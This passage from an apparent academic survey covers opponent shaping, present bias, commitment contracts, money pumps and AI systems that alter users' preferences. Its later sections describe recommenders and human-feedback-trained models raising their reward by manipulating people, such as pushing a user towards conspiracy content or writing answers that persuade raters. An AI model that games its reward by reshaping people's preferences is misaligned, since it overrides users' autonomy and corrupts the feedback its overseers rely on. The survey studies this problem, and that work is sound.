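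In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) propose representing each player's strategy as a readable program. A language model reads the opponent's current program and writes a reply to it, which avoids inference from old data. When the opponent changes, the language model reads the new version. They tested this in coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, where players have little reason to hide their programs. Rivals would have more reason to hide theirs, and a program that reveals an opponent's current strategy may not reveal the goal that will shape its later ones.

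### Guarantees that depend on how much the opponent varies

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, proved a guarantee for a learner that can't see the opponent's moves, only its own rewards and the resulting situations. They measure the learner's regret, which is how far its total reward falls short of a benchmark. The benchmark is what it could have secured if, in each situation, the opponent had been limited to the strategies it actually used at some point. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the regret after $K$ games is at most

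$$\min\left\{\sqrt{K} + (CK)^{1/3},\ \sqrt{LK}\right\}$$

Here $C$ measures how much the opponent's strategies vary, and $L$ is the number of times the opponent switches. An opponent who adjusts slightly after every game has a high $L$ but a low $C$, while one who changes completely but only a few times can have a high $C$ and a low $L$. The learner gets the smaller of the two bounds without needing to know $C$ or $L$ in advance.

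Over a million games, the formula gives 1,000 for a fixed opponent, 2,000 for one that switches four times, and about 10,000 for one that varies as much as possible. These figures are useful only for comparison, because the formula omits constants that can be large.

The algorithm both discards old data and detects changes. For each situation, it divides its experience into periods, each slightly longer than the one before, and learns a new strategy in each period. It also restarts the whole process when the data suggest that the opponent has changed.

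Low regret doesn't necessarily mean a high reward, because the benchmark falls as the opponent uses a wider range of strategies. If the opponent has used every possible strategy, the benchmark is only the reward the learner could guarantee against a perfect adversary. But the regret guarantee holds whatever the reason for the opponent's changes, including a new goal, because the algorithm doesn't infer what the opponent wants.

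### Practice that teaches the opponent

When a player tests a strategy on a learning opponent, the opponent learns about the strategy too. Lyu and Xu (2026), in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, illustrate this with a game in which two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of eight, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The opponent starts by taking two. If the player then takes two, four remain and the opponent can win by taking one, so the player wins only if the opponent mistakenly takes two.

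Suppose the opponent makes this mistake 80% of the time at first, and each game reduces that probability by a twentieth of its current value. On average, the player wins 71% of the first six games, but has only a 59% chance of winning the seventh.

Lyu and Xu consider a player who practises for as long as it likes, then either chooses a strategy for one final game or declines to choose. The strategy should still have at least a certain chance of winning in the final game, such as 60%. They prove that the player can't reliably choose such a strategy if the results alone determine when it stops practising. In the worst case, an opponent who has seen the same results knows when practice will end and corrects its weakness just before the final game. Tossing a coin after practice to decide whether to use the strategy doesn't help, because the stopping time has to be secret.

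In one solution, the player draws a secret number between 0 and 1 before practising. It keeps a score that starts at 0 and rises as evidence for a strategy accumulates, and it stops practising when the score reaches the secret number. The score can rise by at most $\varepsilon$ in any game, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable risk of choosing a strategy that no longer works well enough. If $\varepsilon$ is 5%, an opponent who decides in advance when to correct its weakness has at most a 5% chance of picking the exact moment when practice ends.

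This secrecy requires a lot of practice, because the player has to spread its chance of stopping over many games. If the target is a winning probability of $q$, and the strategy starts out $\Delta$ above it, the number of practice games needed is proportional to

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{\varepsilon \Delta^2}$$

Reducing the risk from 5% to 1% therefore takes five times as much practice. If the player knew that the opponent never changed, it would take only about 50% more. No method can work reliably if the opponent learns so fast that the strategy's advantage disappears before the player has practised enough.

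Lyu and Xu also used records of rock-paper-scissors matches between 21 people and a bot that learned their habits. They replayed each match from round 101 with their method choosing the person's moves. They wanted to find a strategy with at least a 55% chance of winning the next round. With up to 80 practice rounds, the method succeeded in 8.8% of replays, compared with 4.8% for a standard test that assumes a fixed opponent.

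With up to 200 rounds, the method's success rate fell to 1.6%, and the standard test never chose a strategy. The larger allowance led the method to spend 32 rounds instead of 2 on its first check of a strategy, which gave the bot more time to learn it. The method was right at least 94% of the time in simulations, but there the strategy kept its advantage for tens of thousands of games. The theory also assumes that a weakness the opponent has corrected doesn't return while the player keeps using the same strategy.

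### Shaping what an opponent learns

A learning opponent responds to what the modeller does, so the modeller can influence what the opponent learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method for doing this. Researchers now call the general approach opponent shaping.

Suppose two players repeat the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 and 0 if only one defects. Player 2 cooperates with probability $y$ in every round. If player 2 cooperated in the previous round, player 1 cooperates with probability $x$. Otherwise, player 1 defects. Their average payoffs are

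$$V_1 = 1 - xy + 2y, \qquad V_2 = 1 - y + 2xy$$

An ordinary learner treats the other player's strategy as fixed and changes its own to raise its payoff. Player 1 gains by lowering $x$, so it learns to reciprocate less. Player 2 gains from cooperating more only while $x$ is above one half. Once $x$ drops below that, player 2 learns to defect, and both players end up with a payoff of 1.

A LOLA player instead maximises the payoff it expects after the opponent's next learning step. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the numbers that define the two strategies, it updates its own by

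$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\, \nabla_1 V_1 + \delta\eta\, (\nabla_2 V_1)^T\, \nabla_1 \nabla_2 V_2$$

Here $\nabla_1$ and $\nabla_2$ are the rates of change with respect to $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and $\delta$ and $\eta$ are the sizes of the two players' learning steps. The first term after $\theta_1$ is the ordinary learning step. The last term is the effect of a change in player 1's strategy on what player 2 learns, multiplied by how much that effect benefits player 1.

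In the example, the direction of player 1's update is

$$-y + 2\eta(2 - x)$$

If $x = 0.6$, $y = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.5$, this equals $-0.5 + 1.4 = 0.9$, so player 1 reciprocates more and player 2 keeps learning to cooperate. But if player 2 learns more slowly, with $\eta = 0.1$, the result is $-0.5 + 0.28 = -0.22$, so player 1 reciprocates less. LOLA accounts for only one learning step ahead and leaves out benefits that build up over many small steps.

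In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, pairs of ordinary learners usually ended up defecting, while pairs of LOLA players learned to play tit-for-tat. However, LOLA assumes that its opponent is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption makes LOLA inconsistent when two LOLA players meet, since each expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return.

Later methods need less information about how the opponent learns. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes one from 2025, advantage alignment, which also works with more than two players. An action's "advantage" is how much better it is for a player than that player's average result in the same situation. For two players, the method scores an action in round $t$ by

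$$A_1^*(t) = A_1(t) + \beta\gamma \left(\sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A_1(k)\right) A_2(t)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the shaping and $\gamma$ gives less weight to older rounds. If player 1's past advantages add up to a positive number, the formula favours actions that help player 2. If the sum is negative, it favours actions that hurt player 2. The result resembles tit-for-tat, but no programmer has to specify which actions count as cooperation.

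*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) aims to shape the opponent's beliefs instead of its strategy parameters. This can improve play in simple games where the players' interests partly conflict, but in games with hidden roles the results depend heavily on technical settings.

### Shaping a language model

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested whether one language model could shape another. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a small model from Google with two billion parameters. The opponent trained after every 20 rounds to increase its own payoff. The shaper trained only after 100 rounds, to maximise its total over the whole period, so it could learn to accept early losses that made the opponent easier to exploit later. It also saw a running count of past outcomes. The table shows average payoffs per round after training:

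| Game | Each player without shaping | Shaper | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated often at first, cut back sharply, and then held steady while the opponent kept cooperating. After that, it cooperated less and less until it defected almost every time. In the stag hunt, where both players do best by hunting a stag together, shaping helped them both, since without it they usually hunted hares.

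Shaping also helped the opponent when Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The opponent then averaged 2.86 a round instead of 1. In a separate check, a player that saw the extra history but trained normally did not produce the same effect.

The opponent's goal stayed the same throughout, but it learned strategies that served that goal badly. It would have got at least 1 per round in the prisoner's dilemma by always defecting, and averaged 0 in matching pennies by tossing a coin. An observer who saw only the final games and assumed that the opponent was choosing well would wrongly conclude that it preferred to lose.

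These results show how badly a learner can do if it treats a shaper as part of a fixed environment. They are less informative about stronger language models, which might notice that they keep losing. The players were also limited to communicating through their moves, each a single word or letter.

### When the reward changes too

LOLA and the language-model experiments allow the opponent's strategy to change but keep its reward fixed. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) studies cooperation when rewards also change.

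Suppose player 2 in the prisoner's dilemma above stops caring about its own payoff and wants only to finish ahead of player 1. Its new objective is

$$V_2 - V_1 = -3y(1 - x)$$

Unless player 1 reciprocates every time, player 2 now does best by never cooperating. A LOLA player that still uses the old payoffs may keep raising $x$, expecting this to teach player 2 to cooperate, while player 2 learns to defect. The damage is limited because player 1 stops cooperating once player 2 stops. It would be greater if player 1 had to cooperate unconditionally for a while to get player 2 to cooperate.

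Player 1 could detect a problem by checking its predictions of what player 2 will learn. If player 2 had only become a slower learner, it would still move towards cooperation, but in smaller steps. If player 2 consistently moves the other way, it may have a new goal, or it may have come to believe that player 1 no longer reciprocates. Player 1 can test this by reciprocating every act of cooperation for a while. Player 2 should then return to cooperating if its belief was mistaken, but not if it wants to finish ahead.

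## Preferences that reverse over time and how others profit from them

A new goal, like player 2's wish to finish ahead, usually surprises the modeller. But some preferences reverse so regularly that anyone who knows the pattern can predict the reversal. For example, someone plans on Monday to exercise on Tuesday, drops the plan on Tuesday, and by that evening plans to exercise on Wednesday.

Economists call an agent dynamically inconsistent if it prefers a plan in advance but rejects it when the time comes, even though it has learned nothing new.

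### Why plans come undone

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, traced preference reversals to the way people discount the future. Someone may value drinking champagne next 26 September more because it is his birthday, or less because the date is a long way off. The birthday carries the same weight all year, but the effect of the delay changes as the date approaches.

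Strotz proved that an agent who keeps reconsidering its plans will stick to them only if it discounts at a constant rate. Suppose the effort of exercising has a value of -6 that day, the better health it brings has a value of 10 the next day, and each day of delay multiplies a value by a constant $k$. On the day, exercise is worth $-6 + 10k$. The day before, it is worth $k(-6 + 10k)$, which has the same sign, so the agent never changes its mind.

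A present-biased agent gives extra weight to whatever is happening now. The usual formula for its utility at time $t$ is

$$U_t = u_t + \beta \left( \delta u_{t+1} + \delta^2 u_{t+2} + \dots \right)$$

where $u_t$ is the utility it experiences at time $t$, $\delta$ is ordinary discounting at a constant rate, and $\beta$ is a further reduction that applies equally to everything in the future. If $\beta$ is 1, there is no present bias. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 1, so that the agent halves all future amounts. The values of exercising are then

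$$\text{the day before: } 0.5 \times (-6 + 10) = +2, \qquad \text{on the day: } -6 + 0.5 \times 10 = -1$$

The day before, both the effort and the benefit are in the future, so the agent halves both. On the day, it halves only the benefit.

Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, took this formula from a 1968 model of how much one generation cares about the next. Psychologists had found that people's discount rates fall gradually as events get further away, but in the formula they drop only once, between now and later. Laibson used it because it captures the main effect and keeps the mathematics manageable. *"Eyes Open" Self-Control* suggests that most behavioural economists adopted it largely for this convenience.

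In this example, $\beta$ stays constant but the agent's ranking of Tuesday's options changes. A modeller who gives the agent one utility function over those options will be wrong on either Monday or Tuesday, while one who knows $\beta$ can predict both the agent's plan and that the agent will abandon it.

### Agents that mispredict themselves

Economists usually treat a present-biased person as a series of selves playing a game. Each self controls one period and acts on its own preferences, so it has to predict what the later selves will do. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) compares naive people, who believe their later selves will want what they want now, with sophisticated people, who know exactly how their later selves' preferences will differ.

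In one example, a cinema shows a better film each Saturday for four weeks. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to someone who has to miss one of them to write a report. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whichever Saturday she writes it. She counts all future amounts at half their value.

If she is naive, she compares missing a film worth 3 now with missing one worth 5 next week, which counts as 2.5, so she waits. In week two she compares 5 with 4 and waits again. In week three she compares 8 with 6.5, waits once more, and so misses the best film. If she is sophisticated, she works backwards from knowing that she would put the report off in week three. In week two she therefore chooses between losing 5 now and losing 13 later, which counts as 6.5, and she writes the report. Because she can predict this in week one, she can see the mediocre film then without ending up missing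 the best one.

Foresight can also do harm. Suppose instead that she has a coupon for only one of the four films. If she is naive, she plans to wait for the best film, but in week three she sees the great one, because 8 now is more than half of 13. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this, and so expects to see the good film in week two, because 5 now is more than half of 8. The mediocre film in week one is worth more to her than half of 5, so she sees that one.

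| | Film she misses to write the report | Film she sees with the coupon |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | Mediocre (3) | Best (13) |
| Naive | Best (13) | Great (8) |
| Sophisticated | Good (5) | Mediocre (3) |

Even a slight bias can be expensive for a naive person. Suppose she discounts all future costs by 10%, however far off they are, and the cost of a job grows by 10% every week. Next week's cost always looks 1% lower than today's ($0.9 \times 1.1 = 0.99$), so she puts the job off every week. After 20 weeks it costs almost seven times as much. A sophisticated person would delay by a week at most, because waiting two weeks looks 9% more expensive than doing the job today.

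A naive person assumes that her own preferences will not change. She uses Monday's utility function to predict Tuesday's choice, as an outside modeller might, and both are wrong because her preferences change in between. O'Donoghue and Rabin think that most people are partly naive and partly sophisticated. It is naive to predict every evening that you will have more willpower tomorrow, but people who pay for an alcohol clinic must expect to be tempted, which shows some sophistication.

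Sophistication makes present bias harder for others to detect. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, someone can write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. Without present bias, she would write it on Saturday. A sophisticated person with present bias knows that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday, so she writes it on Friday, and an observer would take her for someone who never procrastinates.

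### Paying to be bound

A sophisticated agent can also change the payoffs its later selves face. On Monday, the person who wants to exercise could give a friend $2, to be returned on Tuesday only if she exercises. If each unit of utility is worth a dollar, exercising on Tuesday is then worth $-6 + 5 + 2 = +1$, so she does it. A naive agent would see no need for the arrangement.

Strotz noticed that people even pay to restrict their own future choices. He took his own salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. He thought people would bind themselves more often if they were more certain of their future tastes and opportunities.

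Laibson argued that assets that are hard to sell also act as a commitment. In his model, the owner of such an asset has to start selling it one period before the money arrives, so they can't spend it on a sudden urge. At the end of 1994, American households held $28.5 trillion in domestic assets, over two-thirds of it in pensions, houses and other illiquid forms. That figure is weak evidence of a demand for commitment, since people also buy houses to live in. His model implies that financial products that make it easier to borrow against a house can leave people worse off.

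A contract that forces someone to save would be more direct, but Laibson argues that it may not work because American courts generally don't enforce penalties that exceed the other party's loss, and because the person's later self can renegotiate.

Binding oneself also requires an accurate self-model. Suppose the person who wants to exercise expects to discount the future by 45% on Tuesday but will actually discount it by 50%. She predicts that exercise will be worth −0.5 to her then, so she decides that a deposit of 70 cents will be enough to make her go. It will be worth −1, so she will stay at home and lose the deposit. In *When Commitment Fails*, John presents evidence that people frequently choose commitment contracts that are wrong for them.

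### Selling to people who misjudge themselves

A firm that understands present bias better than its customers do can design contracts around their mistakes. Suppose a gym sells access for Tuesday on the Monday before, and each visit costs the gym 50 cents. It offers two contracts:

| | Plain membership | Membership with a rebate |
|---|---|---|
| Price on Monday | $1.90 | $2.55 |
| Refund for turning up | None | $1.20 |
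| Value a naive customer expects, after paying | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| Value a sophisticated customer expects, after paying | −1.90 | +0.05 |
| Does the buyer turn up? | No | Yes |
| Gym's profit | $1.90 | $0.85 |

The naive customer expects to go to the gym whichever membership she buys, so she picks the plain one, which looks like the better deal. The sophisticated customer knows she wouldn't use a plain membership, so she buys the one with the rebate because it will get her to go. The gym earns more than twice as much from the naive customer, and it doesn't need to know which type each customer is.

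Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler analysed menus of this kind in 2006. In their model, the firm knows that its customers' tastes will change, and the customers differ in how likely they think this is. The most profitable menu offers the more sophisticated customers a way to commit themselves and the more naive ones a contract that exploits their mistake. Like the rangers' menu of patrols for poachers, it sorts people by type. Harsanyi assumed that players know their own utility functions, but these customers are wrong about theirs.

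*Contract Design and Self-Control* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2004) works out what prices such firms should set. If a good is unpleasant now and beneficial later, like exercise, the firm should charge less per use than each use costs it and make up the difference with a flat fee. Customers who overestimate how often they will go pay too high a flat fee in exchange for cheap visits. If a good is pleasant now and costly later, like spending on a credit card, the firm should charge more per use than each use costs it, because customers underestimate how much they will use it. In both cases the firm gains by making it inconvenient to switch and by delaying some of the charges. The theory matches contracts in several industries, including gambling, mobile phones and holiday time-shares. It also implies that present bias lowers customers' welfare in these markets only if they are naive about it.

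### What gym members paid

DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, followed 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England for about three years. At two of the clubs, a customer could pay $70 to $85 for a monthly contract, ten times the monthly fee for an annual contract, or $100 for a ten-visit pass. The monthly contract renewed automatically until the member cancelled, while the annual one expired at the end of the year.

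In their first six months, the 866 people who chose an unsubsidised monthly contract paid an average of $75.26 and went 4.36 times a month, which is $17.27 a visit, compared with $10 on the pass. Four in five would have saved money by paying per visit. Among monthly members who joined early enough to be followed for longer, the average person spent $1,423 in total and could have saved $614.

Monthly members were also slow to cancel. On average, 2.31 full months passed between their last visit and the end of the contract, which would cost someone paying $80 a month about $185. They were 17% more likely than annual members to stay beyond a year, even though they paid extra for the freedom to cancel.

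A dislike of paying at the door might lead people to prefer a flat fee, but it wouldn't make monthly members stay longer than annual ones. Forgetfulness could explain the late cancellations but not the choice of contract. A sophisticated person might choose a flat fee because free visits would encourage her to go, but she would not overestimate how often she would go. In a survey, gym users predicted 9.50 visits a month, more than twice the 4.17 that members made. The survey is the weakest of this evidence because it covered only 48 people in a shopping mall rather than the members in the data.

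DellaVigna and Malmendier conclude that overconfidence explains the findings best. But their data can't show whether members were overconfident about their self-control or about how efficiently they would organise their time. Pressure from sales staff could also explain most of the results.

At $10 a visit, a member would have to go about 7.5 times a month to justify a monthly fee of $75.26. A modeller who saw only the contracts and assumed that members had predicted their own attendance correctly would infer at least that many visits, but members made fewer than five a month.

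### The money pump

An agent can also lose money because its preferences are circular. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea. She has a cup of tea. A trader offers to swap it for water if she adds 10 cents, and she accepts. He then swaps the water for coffee and the coffee for tea, at 10 cents each time. She has her tea back and is 30 cents poorer, and he can start again. Philosophers call this a money pump, and many use it to argue that circular preferences are irrational.

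The argument assumes that each preference is strong enough to be worth 10 cents, that her preferences stay the same during the trades and don't depend on what she has already held or paid, and that she judges each offer on its own.

If she knows that all three offers are coming and that a refusal ends the trading, she can avoid the pump. She would accept the last offer, so accepting the second would leave her with tea. She prefers the water she would already have, so she would refuse the second. She therefore accepts only the first offer and gets water for 10 cents.

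The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who defends money-pump arguments in a 2022 book of that name, answers with a version that works on people who look ahead. She has no drink this time, and faces up to three choices:

1. Take tea for 10 cents, or go on.
2. Take coffee for nothing, or go on.
3. Take water or tea for nothing.

At the third step she would choose water, so at the second she would take the coffee, which she prefers to water. Her choice at the first step is therefore between taking coffee and paying 10 cents for tea, and she pays for the tea. She could have had tea for free by going on twice, but she pays because she correctly predicts that she would choose water instead, much as the sophisticated filmgoer settles for the mediocre film.

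She could escape through resolute choice, which means deciding at the start to go on twice and take the tea, then doing so even though she would by then prefer water. Gustafsson rejects this, arguing that what is rational at any step depends only on what can still happen from there, so an earlier plan gives her no reason to take a drink she likes less. Defenders of resolute choice can reply that people who keep to their plans end up with free tea. If she instead refuses to pay for anything and declines the tea at the first step, she has to act against one of her preferences at some point or end up with coffee, which she likes less than tea for 10 cents.

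This dispute concerns what a rational agent should do. A trader who wants to run a money pump also has to know the agent's preferences and hope that the agent isn't resolute. A modeller who predicts every choice from the agent's preferences between pairs of drinks will be wrong about a resolute agent.

Present bias makes a similar money pump possible without circular preferences. On Monday, the person who wants to exercise would pay a trader $1 for a contract that forces her to go on Tuesday, since going is worth $2 to her. On Tuesday, she would pay him 50 cents to release her, since staying at home is now worth $1 more to her than going. She has spent $1.50 and hasn't exercised, and a naive person may do the same the following week. A sophisticated person would foresee the second offer and refuse to buy a contract that the trader is happy to cancel.

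### Preferences that change only once

Suppose someone pays $10 to switch her weekly delivery from tea to coffee, then comes to prefer tea again and pays $10 to switch back. She has paid $20 to return to where she started, as in a money pump. But the trader can't keep repeating these trades, and she had coffee for as long as she preferred it. Her preferences were never circular, so the money pump argument gives no reason to call her irrational.

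The lesson about contracts also applies when tastes change only once. In Eliaz and Spiegler's model, a firm can profit from a single change of taste if it expects the change and the customer underestimates it. For example, a company that knows most people tire of coffee deliveries within six months can profit by selling two-year subscriptions. The company is likely to know this from its other customers, but a modeller with only one person's record has no earlier change to learn from. The modeller could detect present bias from a few broken plans.

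The case for binding the later self is weaker when preferences change permanently. O'Donoghue and Rabin judge a present-biased person's choices by what she would want if she weighed all periods equally, a standard she usually agrees with for every day except the current one. Someone who has permanently gone off coffee does not keep endorsing her old taste in this way. Strotz compared a person over time to a series of individuals, and doubted that there was a general answer to which of them should decide. If the coffee drinker signs a two-year contract to stop herself from switching, she is only imposing her present taste on a later self who will no longer share it.

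## Modellers that change the preferences they model

A company that sells two-year coffee subscriptions profits from a change of taste that it foresaw but did not cause. A recommender system can cause such a change, because the videos it picks affect what a person later likes. This contradicts the last of the four claims in the stable-preference assumption, that the modeller's own moves do not alter the utility function it is modelling.

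An AI system can learn to change people's preferences even if nobody designed it to. Most methods for training AI systems on human preferences assume that a person has one fixed reward function. The rewards come from the person's reactions, so if the person's preferences change, later rewards reflect the new preferences, but the training process still adds all the rewards together. A system can therefore raise its total reward either by giving people what they want or by changing their preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

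### A reward function that moves

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this situation with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has states $s$, actions $a$, probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. The dynamic version adds the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which covers anything in the person's mind that affects how they judge events. The system's actions change both kinds of state, with probabilities

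$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so a person can judge an event good today and judge the same event bad next month. Each version of the person also has a view about what should happen to the other.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. The two versions of Bob judge each step as follows:

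| | Show conspiracy content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | 100 | −100 |

Original Bob doesn't want to see this content even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist.

Suppose the system's score at each step is the approval of whichever Bob exists at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward:

$$U_{RT} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

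The horizon $H$ is the number of steps the system takes into account. Showing the content at every step gives a reward of $-100$ at the first step and $100$ at each later one, for a total of $100H - 200$. Doing nothing gives a total of $10H$. Doing nothing is therefore better over two steps (20 against 0), but showing the content is better over three (100 against 30) and over ten (800 against 100). Recommenders that maximise clicks over a long period have roughly this objective, because each click depends on the user's preferences at that moment.

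Original Bob could express a stronger dislike of becoming a conspiracy theorist by scoring it below −100, low enough that the system would leave him alone. But the other Bob could then raise his own scores to make the change worthwhile again, and Carroll and colleagues point out that the two could keep doing this forever.

Adding up the scores of different versions of a person is questionable even when nobody exaggerates. In another of their examples, both versions prefer being left alone:

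| | Influence | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0 | 5 |
| After the change | 20 | 25 |

Leaving the person alone for ten steps earns 50. Influencing them at every step but the last earns 185, so the system influences them, which both the original and the changed person oppose. The second row is the first with 20 added to each number, so both rows represent the same preferences. The incentive comes entirely from treating the two scales as comparable. If they are comparable, the changed person may be happier, and one could argue that the system should change them. Carroll and colleagues would respect the person's choice, because both versions of the person agree on it.

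### Eight ways to choose whose evaluation counts

Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he was not yet a conspiracy theorist when the system learned them. Ten steps of conspiracy content then score −1,000, and the system leaves him alone. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist, the same rule makes the system keep him that way. If he happened to return to his original outlook, the system would change him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob for his preferences again every month may not help, because once locked in, he will ask for more of the same.

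A system that judges outcomes by a person's initial preferences can also drive the person away from those preferences. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek has always wanted to be a poet but would hate it once he became one, receiving a reward of −10 per step. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps encouraging him while he is miserable.

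The paper compares eight objectives. The table shows what a system would do under each one, for a Bob who starts with his original outlook and a horizon of more than two steps, and for Derek:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Shows Bob conspiracy content? | Pushes Derek into poetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Yes | No |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Yes | Yes, except at the last step |
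| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | No | Yes |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | No | Yes |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the system | No | Yes |
| Privileged reward | A version the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | No | No |
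| ParetoUD | Every version of the person | No | No |

Final reward gives the system the most freedom to influence people, because it ignores their earlier preferences. It rewards changing Bob's preferences even when there is only one step. The usual way of training language models on human ratings is similar. People rate an answer after reading it, so an answer that persuades them to approve of it scores as well as one that deserves approval.

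A system that looks only one step ahead isn't rewarded for slow manipulation, but it can still be rewarded for influence that works immediately. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, and such a system doesn't account for that loss. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. However, a longer horizon also lets a system find strategies that make users addicted. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system looks. Carroll and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, a recommender that picks each video by the predicted length of the whole viewing session ends up with the same strategy as a system that plans ahead, if its developers keep retraining it on the results.

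The natural shifts objective lets people's preferences develop as they would have without the system. But Derek would have gone on dreaming of poetry, so the system still pushes him into it. A designer who instead favours one version of a person has to know which version is right. Even if the designer chooses correctly, the system can change the person into someone else, as Derek's case shows.

The last two objectives in the table avoid these failures by forbidding a great deal. The constrained objective rules out any policy that changes how the person's preferences would have developed. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy left is to do nothing. ParetoUD allows influence, but only if every version of the person likes the result at least as much as inaction:

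$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Here $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total reward that version $\theta$ expects from policy $\pi$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one for which no alternative would make one version better off without making another worse off.

This works for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. It fails when the versions of a person disagree more sharply, because a single version that prefers inaction can veto any policy, however much the others would gain.

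The condition generalises an idea from the debate about "nudges", small changes in how institutions present choices to people. Paul and Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it made them better off. Pettigrew objected in 2022 that a manipulative nudge could pass this test by changing the preferences people use to judge it, and suggested that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it.

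A better formula may not solve the problem. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised she wants the trainer to nudge her every time. Her preferences are represented by exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but any rule that uses only the numbers must treat them alike. Carroll and colleagues accept in principle that the numbers are incomplete and should reflect why the two cases differ, but they doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant information in practice.

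### The objection that tastes never changed

Perhaps Bob's preferences never changed. Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) argues that it is more useful to treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and that when behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes, including hidden ones.

Their main example is a person who likes good music more the more of it they hear. In their account, people don't value hours of listening in themselves. They value appreciation, which they produce from listening time and from a stock of skill and experience that Stigler and Becker call "consumption capital":

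$$M_j = M(t_j, S_j), \qquad S_j = h(M_{j-1}, M_{j-2}, \dots, E_j)$$

Music appreciation $M_j$ at time $j$ depends on listening time $t_j$ and the stock $S_j$, which grows with past appreciation and with education $E_j$. If a beginner needs two hours to get as much from music as an experienced listener gets in one, a listener who gains experience will choose more appreciation because it takes less time, even though their tastes have not changed.

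Heroin use, by contrast, reduces the stock, so the same euphoria takes more heroin next time. Suppose a user starts with ten doses a month for ten units of euphoria, and later needs two doses for each unit. If the user responds by cutting back only to eight units, heroin use rises to 16 doses a month. On this account, people become addicted because they are unwilling to give up much euphoria when it takes more heroin to produce, whereas the usual view is that addiction causes this unwillingness.

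Bob fits the same pattern. He may always have enjoyed the feeling of seeing through a mystery. Each video taught him more names and plots, so the next one gave him more of that feeling in the same amount of time. On this account, the recommender changed his consumption capital but not his tastes.

Stigler and Becker admit that they have no direct proof of their claim, and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. Their approach is hard to fault as a method of prediction. A modeller can include Bob's condition in the description of the state and use a single function $R(\theta, a)$, which gives conspiracy content −100 when he has his original outlook and 100 when he is a conspiracy theorist. The same unchanging function predicts his reactions in both conditions.

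But the function records only what each Bob thinks of his own situation, so it leaves out original Bob's objection to what happens to him after he changes. A system that maximises the sum of this function is maximising real-time reward, and it shows him the content. Carroll and colleagues prove that any of the other answers can also be written as one fixed reward function, if the state records the whole history. Someone has to decide whose evaluation counts before they can write down the function.

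*Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics* (2009) points out that preferences, together with expectations, determine what people choose, and that economists also use preferences to judge whether an arrangement is acceptable. Bob's tastes can still explain his choices if we redescribe them as stable. As for judging the arrangement, Stigler and Becker do say that a heroin user who accurately foresaw the consequences is better off than if someone had prevented the use. But that argument depends on the user's foresight and choice, and the recommender built up Bob's stock of conspiracy lore without his choosing it.

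### Changed minds, changed beliefs and giving in

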